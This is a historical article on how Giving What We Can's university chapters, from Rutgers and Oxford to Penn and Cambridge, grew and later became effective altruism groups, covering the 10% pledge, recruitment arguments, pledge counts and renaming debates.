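# Giving What We Can student chapters and how they became effective altruism groups

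## The pledge and the first university chapters, 2009 to 2012

Giving What We Can is a society whose members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income, usually for life, to the charities they think do the most good. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched it in Oxford in November 2009 with Bernadette Young, a doctor in training and Ord's wife. From about 2010, volunteers, most of them students, ran local branches, called chapters, at Oxford, Cambridge, Rutgers, Princeton, Harvard and elsewhere. Most of the chapters later became effective altruism groups, which discuss careers and several causes as well as donations. Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to help others most, and then doing it, and also the movement around that project. Some members of these groups now work on AI safety, meaning research and policy to prevent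 serious harm from advanced AI systems, but it is unclear how much of that work goes back to the chapters.

Giving What We Can focused on poverty when it launched in 2009. Peter Singer, a moral philosopher, had argued in 1972 that people in rich countries owe help to the starving just as a passer-by owes it to a child drowning in a shallow pool. When Ord defended similar views as an undergraduate, friends tried to show that his position was absurd by asking why he didn't give all his money to people starving in Africa. Ord came to think it a fair question, according to Philanthropy Impact's report on the launch, *Academic leads 'giving revolution' by pledging £1m of future earnings to charity*. He expected to earn about £1.5 million over an academic career, and could give away £1 million of it by living as he had as a student. The choice of charity mattered at least as much as the sum. By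 Ord's figures, a year of healthy life cost about £30,000 to save in Britain and £2 in the best programmes in poor countries, so his £1 million would save 500,000 such years.

MacAskill had been looking for someone like Ord. In *Getting inspired by cost effective giving*, he recalled that almost all his philosophy colleagues accepted Singer's arguments but none lived by them. In May 2009 he and Ord met for coffee in an Oxford college garden and talked for five hours. Ord described his plan to give away everything he earned above £20,000 a year.

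The society asked for much less than that. *Giving What We Can*, a case study the University of Oxford submitted in 2013 on the public effects of its philosophy research, traces the pledge's design to Ord's work on consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge by results. Ord had concluded that the important thing to assess is a long-term commitment, not each separate act. He had tried assessing each act, and Don Troop of The Chronicle of Higher Education reported in February 2011 that Ord once stood paralysed over whether to spend a few pennies more on a nicer breakfast cereal. A fixed tenth, like the old tithe, leaves donors free to spend the rest without guilt, and people are more likely to meet a standard they find bearable.

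Twenty-three people, including Singer, Ord and Young, had taken the pledge by the launch at Balliol College. Ord, who had saved £10,000 for charity as a student, gave it by cheque to Alan Fenwick, whose Schistosomiasis Control Initiative treats people for parasitic worms. The pledge then covered only organisations fighting poverty in the developing world. The society widened it in 2014, and a later text, on Effective Altruism Funds' *Pledge Information*, refers to improving "the lives of others, now and in the years to come". The pledge was not legally binding and still is not. Volunteers ran the society until the summer of 2012, when it hired its first full-time staff.

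According to Giving What We Can's *Our history*, the organization had 64 members and $21 million in pledged donations after one year, or about $328,000 per member. The total is a forecast of what members would donate over their working lives, and they had donated very little of it by then.

### Rutgers, Princeton and the chapters nobody wrote down

The first American chapter opened at Rutgers University in New Jersey on 2 December 2010. Philosophy doctoral students Nick Beckstead, Mark Lee and Tim Campbell started it. Singer gave the opening lecture, and Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Committed to giving* includes a video of it.

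Beckstead and Lee, both 25, marked the launch by promising far more than a tenth. They pledged half their post-tax income from graduation to retirement, and until then anything they earned above their stipends, according to *Giving It Away Before They've Earned It* (Trachtenberg, 2010). Campbell committed 5% for the time being and hoped to give more once he had a job. Newspapers liked the story. Lee's parents disagreed about whether the plan was wise, according to HuffPost's *Rutgers Students Launch Movement, Promise Half Of Salary To Charities For Life*. Lee said, "I don't think psychologically you will be losing much." Graduate students already lived on little, so half of a professor's salary might feel like a rise.

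The chapter stayed active after the press coverage. On 2 March 2011, Ord and the Rutgers philosopher Larry Temkin spoke at Rutgers on global poverty. The Rutgers Philosophy Department's *Giving What We Can* advertised the event as a "call to action", and the Rutgers Philosophy Newsletter (2011) reported that several hundred students came. Beckstead and Lee also took part in a web chat with the Chronicle of Philanthropy and a teleconference with Bolder Giving, a network of donors.

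Membership of the whole society rose quickly in those months, from 80 in The Chronicle of Higher Education's article of 13 February to 126 in the Rutgers newsletter that spring. The society had needed a year to reach 64 members, and it now gained 46 in a couple of months. The timing fits the American events, but it doesn't prove that they caused the growth, since none of these counts shows where the new members lived. Even if all 46 had attended the big lecture at Rutgers, most of the audience would not have pledged.

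Princeton came next, on 11 April 2011, with talks by Temkin and the economist Jeffrey Sachs. *Philanthropy News* (2011), a blog post from two days earlier, mentions that many people liked the idea but would not promise 10% before they had a steady job, a difficulty that every student chapter would face. Princeton therefore also offered a 1% pledge, open to anyone inside or outside the university. The society had its own student version, which asked for 1% of income until graduation.

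There is little record of the other early chapters. Oxford's has no clear founding date because the society and its first chapter grew out of the same circle of friends. Around the start of 2013, its manager, Ben Hoskin, told the student newspaper Cherwell that virtually all the early members came from Oxford. Cherwell's *Professor inspires wave of charitable donations* credits the branch with £15 million of the £62.4 million pledged worldwide, so about three-quarters of the pledged money came from elsewhere by then. Students made up over 40% of those who had pledged.

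Cambridge and Harvard seem to have had chapters by the end of 2011, but the student newspapers and university pages that mention them don't give their founders or opening dates. Cherwell lists Cambridge before Rutgers among the chapters founded after Oxford's. If the list is in order of founding, Cambridge's chapter was running before December 2010, but the journalist may just as easily have put the English university first. *Making Cam-paign-bridge*, published in the Cambridge student paper Varsity in about late 2013, names only the chapter's leader at the time, third-year student Nick Robinson. Harvard's chapter is even harder to trace. It is not on Cherwell's list, though the University of Oxford's 2013 case study includes it alongside UC San Diego, Warwick, Birmingham, Canberra and Switzerland. The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* dates an undergraduate effective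 altruism group there to about 2013 and names Ben Kuhn as an early co-president, but that group was separate from the Giving What We Can chapter.

### The case for recruiting

Erwan Atcheson, who helped to set up chapters in Belfast and Glasgow, explained why in a guide for Giving What We Can. In about 2011 he heard a podcast in which Ord asked whether people could do more good with their time or their money. Ord said money, because an hour's pay sent to a deworming charity does more good than an hour of almost any volunteering. But he made an exception for his own unpaid work on the society. He said that getting other people to give has a "multiplier effect", and that in one year he had already raised more than he would earn in the rest of his life.

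He was right on paper, since members had promised $21 million in the first year and Ord's expected lifetime earnings were roughly $2.4 million. However, the money described as "raised" was money that members had promised to give.

Atcheson calculated that if he pledged and persuaded one other person with a similar income to do the same, he would double his effect on the world. Recruiting one more person each year for the rest of his life would multiply it about fifty times. Anyone who recruits more than one such person brings about more giving through their recruits than through their own donations.

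On the eve of the Rutgers launch, the philosopher Richard Chappell estimated how many lives a member could save by giving over a lifetime. A member who earned $60,000 a year for 40 years and gave away a tenth would donate $240,000. Chappell assumed that the best charities could save a life for $500, so those donations would save 480 people. In 2016 he added a note calling that cost far too optimistic and citing the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate at the time, about $3,000. At that cost, the same donations would save 80 people. GiveWell's estimates for its top charities have mostly run from about $3,500 to $5,500 in recent years, and at $5,000 per life the donations would save 48.

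Others shared Chappell's optimism. The Chronicle of Higher Education repeated a calculation from the society's website that Ord's $1.6 million could save as many as 2,100 lives, or one for every $760. By 2013, the University of Oxford equated $130 million in pledges with nearly 57,000 lives, or about $2,280 each, and The Washington Post used a figure of $2,500 per life saved from malaria.

| Assumed cost of saving a life | Lives saved by $240,000 | Origin of the cost |
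|---|---|---|
| $500 | 480 | Chappell, December 2010 |
| about $760 | 315 | The Chronicle of Higher Education, February 2011 |
| about $2,280 | 105 | University of Oxford, 2013 |
| $2,500 | 96 | The Washington Post, about 2013 |
| $3,000 | 80 | Chappell's correction, 2016 |
| about $5,000 | 48 | GiveWell, recent years |

A tenfold underestimate of the cost of saving a life is embarrassing, but it does little to weaken the argument for recruitment. The recruiter's own donations also save fewer lives than estimated, so a recruit still doubles the total. The argument depends more on two other assumptions.

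One is that people keep their pledges. In December 2010 nobody could know whether they would, since the oldest pledge was thirteen months old and many of the people pledging had no salary yet. Guy Ward, a first-year law student at Oxford, told Cherwell that a lifetime promise seemed risky because "you never know when you could hit on hard times". *Philanthropy News* briefly gives the supporters' partial answer, that a public promise may help people to follow through and may set an example for others. This is plausible, but it wasn't evidence about what a 22-year-old would be donating at 50.

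The other assumption is that recruits would otherwise have given nothing. Only the counterfactual effect counts, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the recruiter. The early members were a poor test of this assumption because many were already inclined to give. Ord had decided to give away most of his income before the society existed, so his $1.6 million probably shouldn't count towards what it achieved, although the pledge totals include it. MacAskill's colleagues, by contrast, had accepted Singer's arguments for years without acting on them, so a friend's encouragement and a form to sign might have changed what they did.

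Both doubts can be included in the calculation by multiplying each recruit's $240,000 by the share of pledged money that arrives, and then by the share of that money the person would not have given anyway. If each share is one half, a figure chosen purely for illustration, a recruit adds $60,000 instead of $240,000, which saves 12 people at $5,000 a life. The recruiter would then need four recruits, not one, to match a fully kept pledge of their own. Claims of credit can also overlap. If Singer's lecture, Ord's website and a student organiser all contributed to the same pledge, and each of the three people claims all of it, their claims add up to three times the money.

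Even so, the argument would hold under much more pessimistic assumptions, because recruiting seemed to take so little time. Atcheson thought 20 to 30 hours over several months could be enough to set up a lasting chapter. This was perhaps too optimistic, since he said he had tried "all sorts of things" for two years before one got going. But if even a few hundred hours brought in four or five people who gave for decades as a result, almost nothing else a student could do would help the poor as much. The argument fails only if chapters bring in almost no such people, and in 2011 nobody could tell whether they did.

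### 80,000 Hours and a new name

Ord's exception for his own work was awkward for a society about donations, because if some uses of time do more good than a lifetime of giving, a person's choice of work may matter more than the tenth of their salary they give away. In February 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd, an Oxford student, quietly launched a project to advise people on careers that do good. They first called it High Impact Careers and later 80,000 Hours, which is roughly the length of a working life. According to MacAskill's *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’*, this moved the Oxford circle away from charity alone and towards "ethical life-optimisation".

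Two projects with overlapping volunteers needed money for salaries, and around August 2011 their directors decided to set up a single charity to oversee both. The charity had no name, and the people it was for had only a half-joking one, "super-hardcore do-gooders". In an email that October, MacAskill complained that the lack of a decent word had become an obstacle. Weeks of brainstorming followed, and on 5 December 2011 the group voted on a shortlist that included Rational Altruist Community, Effective Utilitarian Community, Big Visions Network and Optimal Altruism Network. Centre for Effective Altruism won by a clear margin. MacAskill lists seventeen voters, including Beckstead and Lee of the Rutgers chapter, but says he may have missed someone.

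The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our history* presents the term "effective altruism" as the group's invention. Readers of MacAskill's account soon found earlier uses. A wiki page from January 2003 was headed "EffectiveAltruism", and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, mentioned an "effective altruist" in 2007. Yudkowsky declined to take credit for coining the term on the basis of one mention.

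The new centre became a registered charity in 2012. MacAskill had expected it to be a legal shell with no public presence, and he thought "effective altruism" was too abstract a phrase to catch on. Lee and Geoff Anders, of the research group Leverage, disagreed with him about the phrase, and he has since conceded that they were right.

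## What the chapters did and how many pledges they brought, 2013 to early 2017

A chapter was usually a handful of students with a mailing list. At Brandeis University near Boston, five first-years started one after seeing a Facebook post about effective altruism, according to The Brandeis Hoot's *New club plans to donate to wide range of charities*. In his guide for Giving What We Can, Atcheson advised organisers to use every event to add names to the list, explain the pledge and find people who might help with the next one. He estimated that an event took six to eight hours of work, most of it spent on posters, Facebook posts and announcements in lectures. Belfast's chapter invited Alan Fenwick of the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative and planned a debate and a concert. Glasgow's drew a large audience for Peter Singer and held a charity pub crawl. About half the volunteers in Belfast and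 Glasgow had never heard of effective altruism before, and most said they would pledge once they had full-time jobs.

Oxford's chapter aimed its Pledge 2012 campaign at students who had no wage yet, and some of them gave up alcohol for it, Cherwell's *New Year's charity drive* (2012) reported. Warwick's chapter instead persuaded professors, including the political theorist Adam Swift, to give away 10% for a month and then describe the experience, according to Giving What We Can's *Why You Should Make It to Chapters' Day* (2015).

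Small events could work well for recruiting organisers. In Manchester, the chapter's founder showed a recording of Singer's TED talk, told the audience he wanted people to start a chapter with him, and took questions. About seven people were keen, and he formed his first committee from them. Giving What We Can's guide for volunteer mentors recommended the same approach and warned new chapters against holding a big launch lecture before they had enough helpers to fill a hall with 300 people.

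### The Giving Game at Penn

The chapter at the University of Pennsylvania had two active members in early 2014, the graduate student Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and a first-year, Peter Buckley. They wanted to launch it with a lecture by Singer but had nobody to help organise one, so they decided to start with a Giving Game, in which participants discuss a few charities and choose which one receives a sponsor's money. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan wrote in *Launching a campus group with a Giving Game* that nobody on campus knew who they were, so they offered to run the game at a party for the second issue of IMPACT, a student magazine on social causes. IMPACT promised snacks and about 60 people.

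Jon Behar, who created Giving Games at the charity The Life You Can Save, advised them to offer only two charities, because more would overwhelm people with information. They chose the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor households.

The doors opened at 7 pm one evening in March. At 7.15 the hosts took five minutes to explain the rules and the two charities. The audience then split into five groups and talked for half an hour. Each group had printed reviews of the charities, a laptop and a host who already knew about effective altruism. People then voted on two laptops. Everyone could direct $5 to one of the charities, and another $5 if they left an email address. At 8 pm O'Keeffe-O'Donovan began a half-hour talk on effective giving, which he considered an important part of the evening, but only about half the audience stayed, because the others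 had voted and thought the event was over. He concluded that he should have put the vote last, since nearly everyone would have stayed to make sure their $10 went to charity.

Sixty-three people took part, sending $370 to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative and $210 to GiveDirectly. The sponsors had promised up to $500 of this $580, and O'Keeffe-O'Donovan had agreed to cover the rest. If all 63 used their first $5, then 53 of them also left an address to get the second, which was a weak sign of interest. Thirty-four ticked a box to say they might get involved. After follow-up emails and a few meetings over coffee, four joined the committee, more than the one or two O'Keeffe-O'Donovan had hoped for.

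With a committee in place, the chapter planned its launch with Singer for 22 October 2014, as The Daily Pennsylvanian announced. Pledges came slowly. Four students took the 10% Pledge in April 2015, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Students pledge 10 percent of future income* (2015). One of them, Buckley, had co-founded the chapter and might well have pledged without it. Another, Mark Toubman, said other undergraduates were especially hard to convince. At Penn's business school, a separate group called One for the World asked MBA students for only 1% of their future earnings. It had 60 pledges that spring and was aiming for 200. At equal incomes, sixty people giving 1% donate as much as six giving 10%, so One for the World was probably raising more at Penn than the chapter was.

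### The Cambridge New Year event

In December 2014 Ravi Patel, a medical student at Cambridge, and Luke Ilott led a group of students who used a Facebook event to ask people to take the pledge as their New Year's resolution. They made a video and invited about 14,000 people, of whom 571 said they would take part and 202 said maybe. New members announced their pledges on the page, and national newspapers covered the campaign. By 6 January people "all around the world" were pledging because of the video, according to Giving What We Can's *New Year's Resolutions and Giving* (2015). The society gained 223 members in December and January, nearly twice as many as in all of 2013.

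Giving What We Can estimated in its review of the year that the event led to 83 of the new members. Other estimates from staff and volunteers were over 100 and about 150. The 83 are people who clicked "attend" or "maybe" on the Facebook page and then joined. That count leaves out anyone who watched the video and pledged without responding on the page, and includes people who would have pledged anyway. About 30 people joined in a typical month of 2014, so 223 in two months is roughly 160 more than usual, though Christmas probably accounts for some of those. Giving What We Can had also just widened the pledge beyond poverty, but that explains little of the rise, because only 7 of the 83 said they would give to other causes.

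It is even harder to say how much credit the Cambridge chapter deserves. The event's organisers weren't involved in the chapter, but they knew about Giving What We Can because of it, so the event probably wouldn't have happened without the chapter. The society would have credited the chapter with none of the 83 pledges if it had counted only those made at chapter meetings, but with nearly all of them if it had counted everyone who wouldn't have pledged without the chapter. By the second method, Patel and Ilott could have claimed the same people just as fairly.

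Asking new members didn't settle how many pledges the chapters had brought. Some people left their chapter off the joining form, and staff learned only in a Skype call that they belonged to one. The society's director of community asked 80 members, of whom 27 had dealt with a chapter before joining. About a third of new members had heard of the society through a friend, but nobody knew how many of those friends were in chapters.

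The campaign may also have brought forward some pledges that would have been made later. If a graduate earning £25,000 pledges in January 2015 instead of January 2016, the earlier date adds one year's donation of £2,500, not forty years of donations. If a student with no income pledges a year earlier, it may add nothing.

### From 15 chapters to about 40

The number of chapters grew from 15 at the end of 2013 to 26 at the end of 2014, by Giving What We Can's count. Around the time of the Cambridge event, staff decided that supporting chapters would be more efficient than organising events themselves, and in March 2015 Jonathan Courtney became director of outreach to work on chapters. By the middle of that year the number of chapters had reached about 40. Membership grew at a similar rate, from 391 at the end of 2013 to 1,118 in the middle of 2015. The similar growth doesn't show which caused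 the other, because chapters recruit members and members also start chapters.

Staff also tried to start chapters at universities where they knew nobody, which they called seeding. Giving What We Can's *Guide to Easy Chapter Creation* gives instructions based on Atcheson's experience, and credits him with starting the Belfast and Glasgow chapters remotely in less than 20 hours each. A volunteer would open a Facebook account in the name of the future chapter, join every relevant local group and post a link. A note in the guide says these posts might seem "too-spammy". The volunteer would then email the main student organisation and departments such as philosophy, economics, mathematics and computer science. Ten to fifteen people would probably reply, and two or three of them would form the core of the chapter. Once the chapter had a few organisers, a mentor would call them, weekly at first,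 because new chapters found their first term the hardest.

In 2015 Giving What We Can planned to contact 500 places with two partners, the Local Effective Altruism Network and the Effective Altruism Foundation, but they reached only about 250. In its review of early 2016, Giving What We Can admitted that it had fallen short of its own goal and that its partners had done less than it expected. Staff had expected one approach in ten to produce a chapter, and the actual rate was a bit higher, which suggests 25 or more new chapters. They learned that professors were more useful contacts than student body presidents, and that working through people they knew would be better than writing to strangers. Too few volunteers came forward as mentors, and staff were slow to follow up. It was too early to tell how many of the new chapters would last.

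Opinions differed on what a new chapter was worth. *The value of starting a Giving What We Can EA chapter*, which a staff member posted in early 2015, predicted that a chapter would gain three to five new members in its first year. It valued each pledge at $20,000. A median American earner would give $150,000 or more over a career, but the lower figure allowed for members who stopped giving and for money that members would have given anyway. The first year's pledges would therefore be worth $60,000 to $100,000 to effective charities, or at least $120 for every hour of work, even if the organisers spent 40 hours a month on the chapter.

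A reader who had worked with the chapters replied that the median chapter produced no new members in a year, and that one or two was a good result even for hard-working chapters. The staff member conceded that three to five was probably optimistic, since the average included chapters that had been running for years, but thought that most chapters that had a successful first year brought in at least one or two people. The reader agreed that the median of zero included chapters that had fizzled out.

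The failures should count, though, because students who start a chapter can't know in advance whether it will fail. The mentors' guide values a new chapter at two pledges of $20,000 each, or about $83 an hour for a student who works 40 hours a month for a year. (A footnote in the guide assumes five pledges instead, which gives a total of $100,000 rather than $40,000.) Even one pledge would be worth about $42 an hour, which is more than most students could earn and give away in the same time.

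The value of each pledge was also uncertain. In early 2016, 45% of members had never signed in to the web page for recording donations, so Giving What We Can knew little about whether they kept their pledges. The $20,000 figure looks reasonable in hindsight, as the organization's evaluation for 2023–2024 estimates that each pledge generates roughly $15,000 that high-impact charities would not otherwise have received.

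### How the later campaigns compared

The society repeated the New Year campaign in the next two winters and also tried approaching people one at a time. The results are hard to compare because the figures measure different things.

| Effort | New members | Who the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge event, 2014 to 2015 | 83 | People who responded to the Facebook event and then joined |
| Second drive, 2015 to 2016 | 60 to 90 | Estimated extra members because of the drive |
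| 100 hours of individual outreach, 2015 | 9 | People who pledged after staff contacted them |
| Third campaign, 2016 to 2017 | 51 of 318 | People who said they first heard of the society through a chapter |

The second drive ran from 10 December 2015 to 10 January 2016, and a volunteer, Linchuan Zhang, helped lead it. Cambridge's chapter made another video, and Giving What We Can's *Do something incredible this New Year* (2015) urged readers to share it. On Facebook, 311 people said they would take part, down from 571 the year before. Staff thought the first event had done so well partly because it reached people who had previously had little contact with Giving What We Can, and they did not expect to match it every year.

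The core team spent about 400 hours on the drive, or two and a half months of full-time work. That is four to seven hours for each extra pledge, compared with eleven for individual outreach. The gap is probably smaller, because the 400 hours exclude the time of dozens of people who wrote posts and messaged their friends. But the outreach went to people who had already shown an interest, for instance by attending an effective altruism conference, and some of them might have pledged anyway.

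In the third campaign, 51 of the 318 new members, or 16%, said they first heard of the society through a chapter, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, January 2017* (2017). The true share may be higher, because members had often left chapters off their forms before. If there were still at least 40 chapters, that is little more than one person per chapter. Cambridge did far better, with 17 students pledging over the same New Year and joining 130 Cambridge students and graduates who already had, according to Effective Altruism: Cambridge's *Pledge Panel*. Probably a few strong chapters brought in most of the pledges and many brought in none.

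### Objections in the student press

One contributor to Varsity joked that articles about the pledge appeared in Cambridge's student papers so regularly that you could set a clock by them. In *Why I'm giving 10 per cent of my income to charity*, Zack Hassan complained that charities do work the government should do, and that they treat the symptoms of problems rather than the causes. He also worried that people might forget small local charities if everyone gave "effectively". He pledged anyway, reasoning that a tenth was affordable when the average Cambridge graduate started on £25,797. Nobody enforced the pledge, so he could also be flexible if he found another cause he cared about.

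An Oxford student raised two more objections in Cherwell's *I'm taking the 10% giving pledge*. One was that effective altruism feels cold, since it's hard to tell someone who has lost relatives to cancer that a cancer charity is a poor use of money. The student replied that people compare good causes all the time, and that effective altruists do it carefully because they want to help. The other was that when charities run free clinics and schools, citizens demand less from their governments, so public services get worse and corrupt politicians stay in power. The student found this harder to answer, and said only that the poorest states couldn't provide such services soon, while donors could help people now. That is a good reason to donate, but the donations could still delay a working public health service. The objection is weaker against GiveDirectly, which the student mentions, because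 the cash it gives doesn't replace a clinic or a school.

Amy Hawkins argued in *Why The Pledge is not enough* that jobs in the City of London make some people richer and others poorer, so a banker who gives away a tenth still supports the system that keeps people poor. She compared the pledge to technology companies paying for women to freeze their eggs when they should stop penalising women for having children. She thought pledging was better than doing nothing, but she wanted students to change the system.

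Varsity published a reply arguing that Hawkins had confused the pledge with earning to give, which means choosing a highly paid job to donate more. The pledge doesn't require members to take any particular job. They can give to charities that try to change the system, and they can also campaign. The average person gives away less than 1% of their lifetime income, so making it normal to give a tenth would itself change the system.

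This is a fair reading of the newly widened pledge, although the society's recommended charities still worked on malaria and parasitic worms. The confusion was also understandable, because 80,000 Hours did encourage some students to earn to give, and its Cambridge group worked closely with the Giving What We Can chapter. The two groups jointly hosted a talk by David Goldberg, *How I Raised $178 Million for Effective Charity in Under Two Years*. Goldberg's organisation, Founders Pledge, asks entrepreneurs to promise to give charity at least 2% of what they personally make from selling their companies.

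## How the chapters became effective altruism groups, 2014 to 2023

The pledge that Varsity's contributors argued over had changed twice in 2014. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and blogger, dated the changes in *GWWC Pledge History* (2023) by comparing archived copies of the society's website.

| When the text appeared | What members promised their donations would do |
|---|---|
| July 2011 or earlier | "fight poverty in developing countries" |
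| Between February and June 2014 | "help people in developing countries, now and in the years to come" |
| November 2014 | "improve the lives of others, now and in the years to come" |

Kaufman found no record of anyone discussing the first change when it was made, although it considerably widened where members could donate. A member could now donate to reduce the risk of human extinction if they thought the benefit to people in poor countries was enough on its own to justify the donation.

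Giving What We Can proposed the second change in October 2014. Staff expected it to matter mostly to people who wanted to help animals, because anyone worried about the distant future could already join. Their example was donating to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied extinction risks, including those from AI. Singer and MacAskill both had books on effective altruism due the next year. Staff feared that the term would become popular and lose its meaning, so they wanted one clear action that everyone in the movement could take. They didn't want to add a second pledge, because their earlier "Give More Tomorrow" pledge, for people waiting for a first job or a pay rise, had mostly caused confusion.

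A member called Gregory objected strongly. He argued that almost everyone who takes morality seriously agrees that it is good to help the desperately poor, but that far fewer feel the same about helping farm animals or preventing human extinction. In his view, the focus on poverty therefore attracted people who didn't accept the rest of effective altruism, and who kept the movement from becoming insular and arrogant. He worried that the society's mission would be "incrementally hollowed out" to suit those who thought poverty a distraction. Staff replied that the research, the talks and the website would all stay focused on poverty.

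That lasted less than two years, until July 2016, when the Centre for Effective Altruism announced a shift away from global poverty towards "cause neutrality" and replaced the society's own list of recommended charities with GiveWell's. Gregory was right about the direction of the change, but the new wording probably did little to cause it, because few of the first people to take the new pledge planned to give to causes other than global poverty, and the Centre had separate reasons for reorganising.

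### Too many helpers

By 2015 four organisations were supporting local groups. Giving What We Can and Effective Altruism Outreach were both part of the Centre. The Local Effective Altruism Network was a volunteer-minded project that started groups around the world, and the Effective Altruism Foundation worked mainly in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The four began planning together that summer. *Local EA Groups*, their plan for early 2016, split the work into small tasks and listed duplicated work as a risk. Giving What We Can took on mentoring, a gathering of British chapters and the search for organisers at ten more universities. Effective Altruism Outreach handled small grants and requests for speakers, the Network ran the newsletter and built websites, and the Foundation arranged translations.

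In *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2016) admitted that two of the Centre's teams were both trying to grow local groups, which confused staff, donors and the groups themselves. The founders had kept 80,000 Hours apart from Giving What We Can in 2011 because they expected earning to give to be controversial and thought donors and people looking for career advice were very different audiences. By 2016, however, outsiders treated all the projects as one organisation. Money was also easier to find, so there was less need for separate projects to appeal to different donors.

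In July 2016 Giving What We Can merged with Effective Altruism Outreach, the policy-focused Global Priorities Project, and the Centre's central team. MacAskill became chief executive. 80,000 Hours stayed autonomous. The pledge and the Giving What We Can website continued, but the society no longer had its own team.

MacAskill also said the Centre would encourage new groups to use the name "effective altruism", though it wouldn't stop anyone from starting a Giving What We Can group. Most founders were already choosing the newer name, so the policy partly followed existing practice. By the summer of 2017 only a small minority of groups still called themselves Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours, and the Centre supported them like the rest.

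### Cambridge and the other universities

EA Cambridge invited people to a party at Downing College on 28 April 2017 and announced that the university's Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours groups were joining with a third, Future of Sentience Cambridge, under one name. The first two had worked closely for years. The Giving What We Can chapter was also one of the strongest anywhere, with 17 new pledges the previous winter, so it can't have given up its name because it was failing.

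Warwick's Giving What We Can group formed in about 2012 and later became EA Warwick, according to a former organiser (OllieRodriguez, 2023, *OllieBase's Quick takes*). In 2016, Penn's chapter kept its name but joined a new umbrella group, Penn Effective Altruism, alongside an 80,000 Hours group and an animal rights group.

Harvard's group doesn't seem to have grown out of a Giving What We Can chapter. It started in 2012 or 2013, and Kuhn (2013) called it Harvard High-Impact Philanthropy in *How Philosophy Made My Life Awesome*. He had heard Singer speak at his high school and later met Kaufman and Kaufman's wife, Julia Wise. In a later guide for organisers, Kuhn described building the group up from a single member and didn't mention inheriting anything from a chapter.

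Oxford and Princeton had chapters before the Centre's founders settled on the term "effective altruism" in December 2011. Oxford's later effective altruism group probably grew out of its chapter, since the chapter, the society's staff and the Centre shared a city and many of the same people. It is closer to a guess that Princeton's did too, because student chapters often ended when their organisers graduated, and the later group may have had no connection to the chapter launched in 2011.

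### From donations to careers

MacAskill's announcement also promised "means neutrality", which meant no longer assuming that donating is the best way to help. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Fundraising for 2017* reported over 70 student and local groups and said that most of their value came from what members would do in their careers. It named five organisations that had hired members: GiveWell, 80,000 Hours, the Effective Altruism Foundation, Animal Charity Evaluators and the Centre itself. All five promoted effective altruism or advised donors, and none was an AI safety organisation, so the evidence at this point mostly showed that the movement hired its own members.

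Some students had reached the same view earlier. John Sturm, Kuhn's co-president at Harvard, complained in response to an article on the value of starting a chapter that readers might think chapters only produced donations. He thought that most of the impact at universities arguably came from members' career choices, whether or not they pledged.

Later figures help explain why this view prevailed. In a small 2024 survey that OllieRodriguez helped build, staff at effective altruism organisations estimated the value of hiring their first choice instead of their second. The average was about $51,000 for a junior post and $455,000 for a senior one. Giving What We Can has recently valued a pledge at roughly $15,000, so a junior hire would be worth about three pledges and a senior hire about thirty. A hard-working chapter gaining one or two members a year would need two or three years to match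 one junior hire.

These numbers are limited evidence because few people answered, and those who did had an interest in making their jobs sound important. As with pledges, a student group also deserves credit only for the careers it changed. Careers are harder to check than pledges, which have a date and a percentage, because a career may take ten years to show results. The Centre conceded that this made the groups' impact hard to measure.

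OllieRodriguez's account of the Warwick group shows how organisers came to judge success. It lists fourteen people who were in the group between about 2014 and 2020, including OllieRodriguez, and gives their jobs but not what they donated. At least three worked on AI safety or AI governance. OllieRodriguez wasn't sure that the people listed would credit the group with any influence on their careers.

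At the end of 2016, the Centre still treated new pledges as one of its main measures of success. It had gained 945 in a year and was considering grants to chapters to encourage more. But once staff believed that most of a group's value lay in careers, organisers with limited time had good reason to spend it on career advice.

### The argument over the name

Supporters of a single name pointed out that groups called Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and effective altruism did much the same things. People often hear of an idea several times before they look into it, and each mention has more effect if the name stays the same. A student who searches for "effective altruism" also finds a worldwide network, which makes a group of six people look more substantial.

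The phrase "effective altruism", however, is broad and abstract, and it translates badly into some languages. Students in Rotterdam called their group Positive Impact Society Erasmus partly because the phrase sounds forced in Dutch. Newcomers can tell what a group offers if its name mentions giving or careers. Separate names also limit the damage to other groups when one is embarrassed in the newspapers.

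Kuhn's experience at Harvard is relevant to the first complaint. When students at his first activities fair asked what Harvard Effective Altruism was, he sheepishly explained that it tried to find the best ways to improve the world and then do them. In three hours he recruited only one person who came to more than one meeting, which he blamed on his own embarrassment. He later did much better in a dining hall, under the same name, by handing people a dollar and asking which charity should get it. So a group can recruit despite an abstract name, though it helped that Kuhn started with something concrete.

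The mix of causes may matter more than the name. In an experiment, Kuhn's group let some students choose between three poverty charities, and others between one poverty charity, one that promoted effective giving and one that worked on existential risks. Students given the second list were significantly less likely to leave an email address. This was one experiment at one university, but it supports Gregory's view that poverty was the easier introduction.

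A different name might not have protected a chapter from effective altruism's troubles. In its evaluation for 2023 and 2024, Giving What We Can found that pledges were growing about 40% more slowly than in 2020 to 2022, and attributed this partly to slower growth in effective altruism as a whole. The slowdown followed the collapse in November 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. Giving What We Can seems to have been affected by the movement's troubles even though it had kept its own name.

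### One for the World

At Penn, some organisers kept their focus on donations but asked people to give less. Two MBA graduates, Kate Epstein and Josh McCann, had founded One for the World, the group with the 1% pledge. By 2016, O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, of the Giving What We Can chapter, was one of the two graduate chairs of One for the World. The Daily Pennsylvanian reported that he had pledged 10% in 2011, when he got his first job. He said that Americans give about 3% of their income to charity on average, and that One for the World asked them to send at least a third of that to the most effective organisations.

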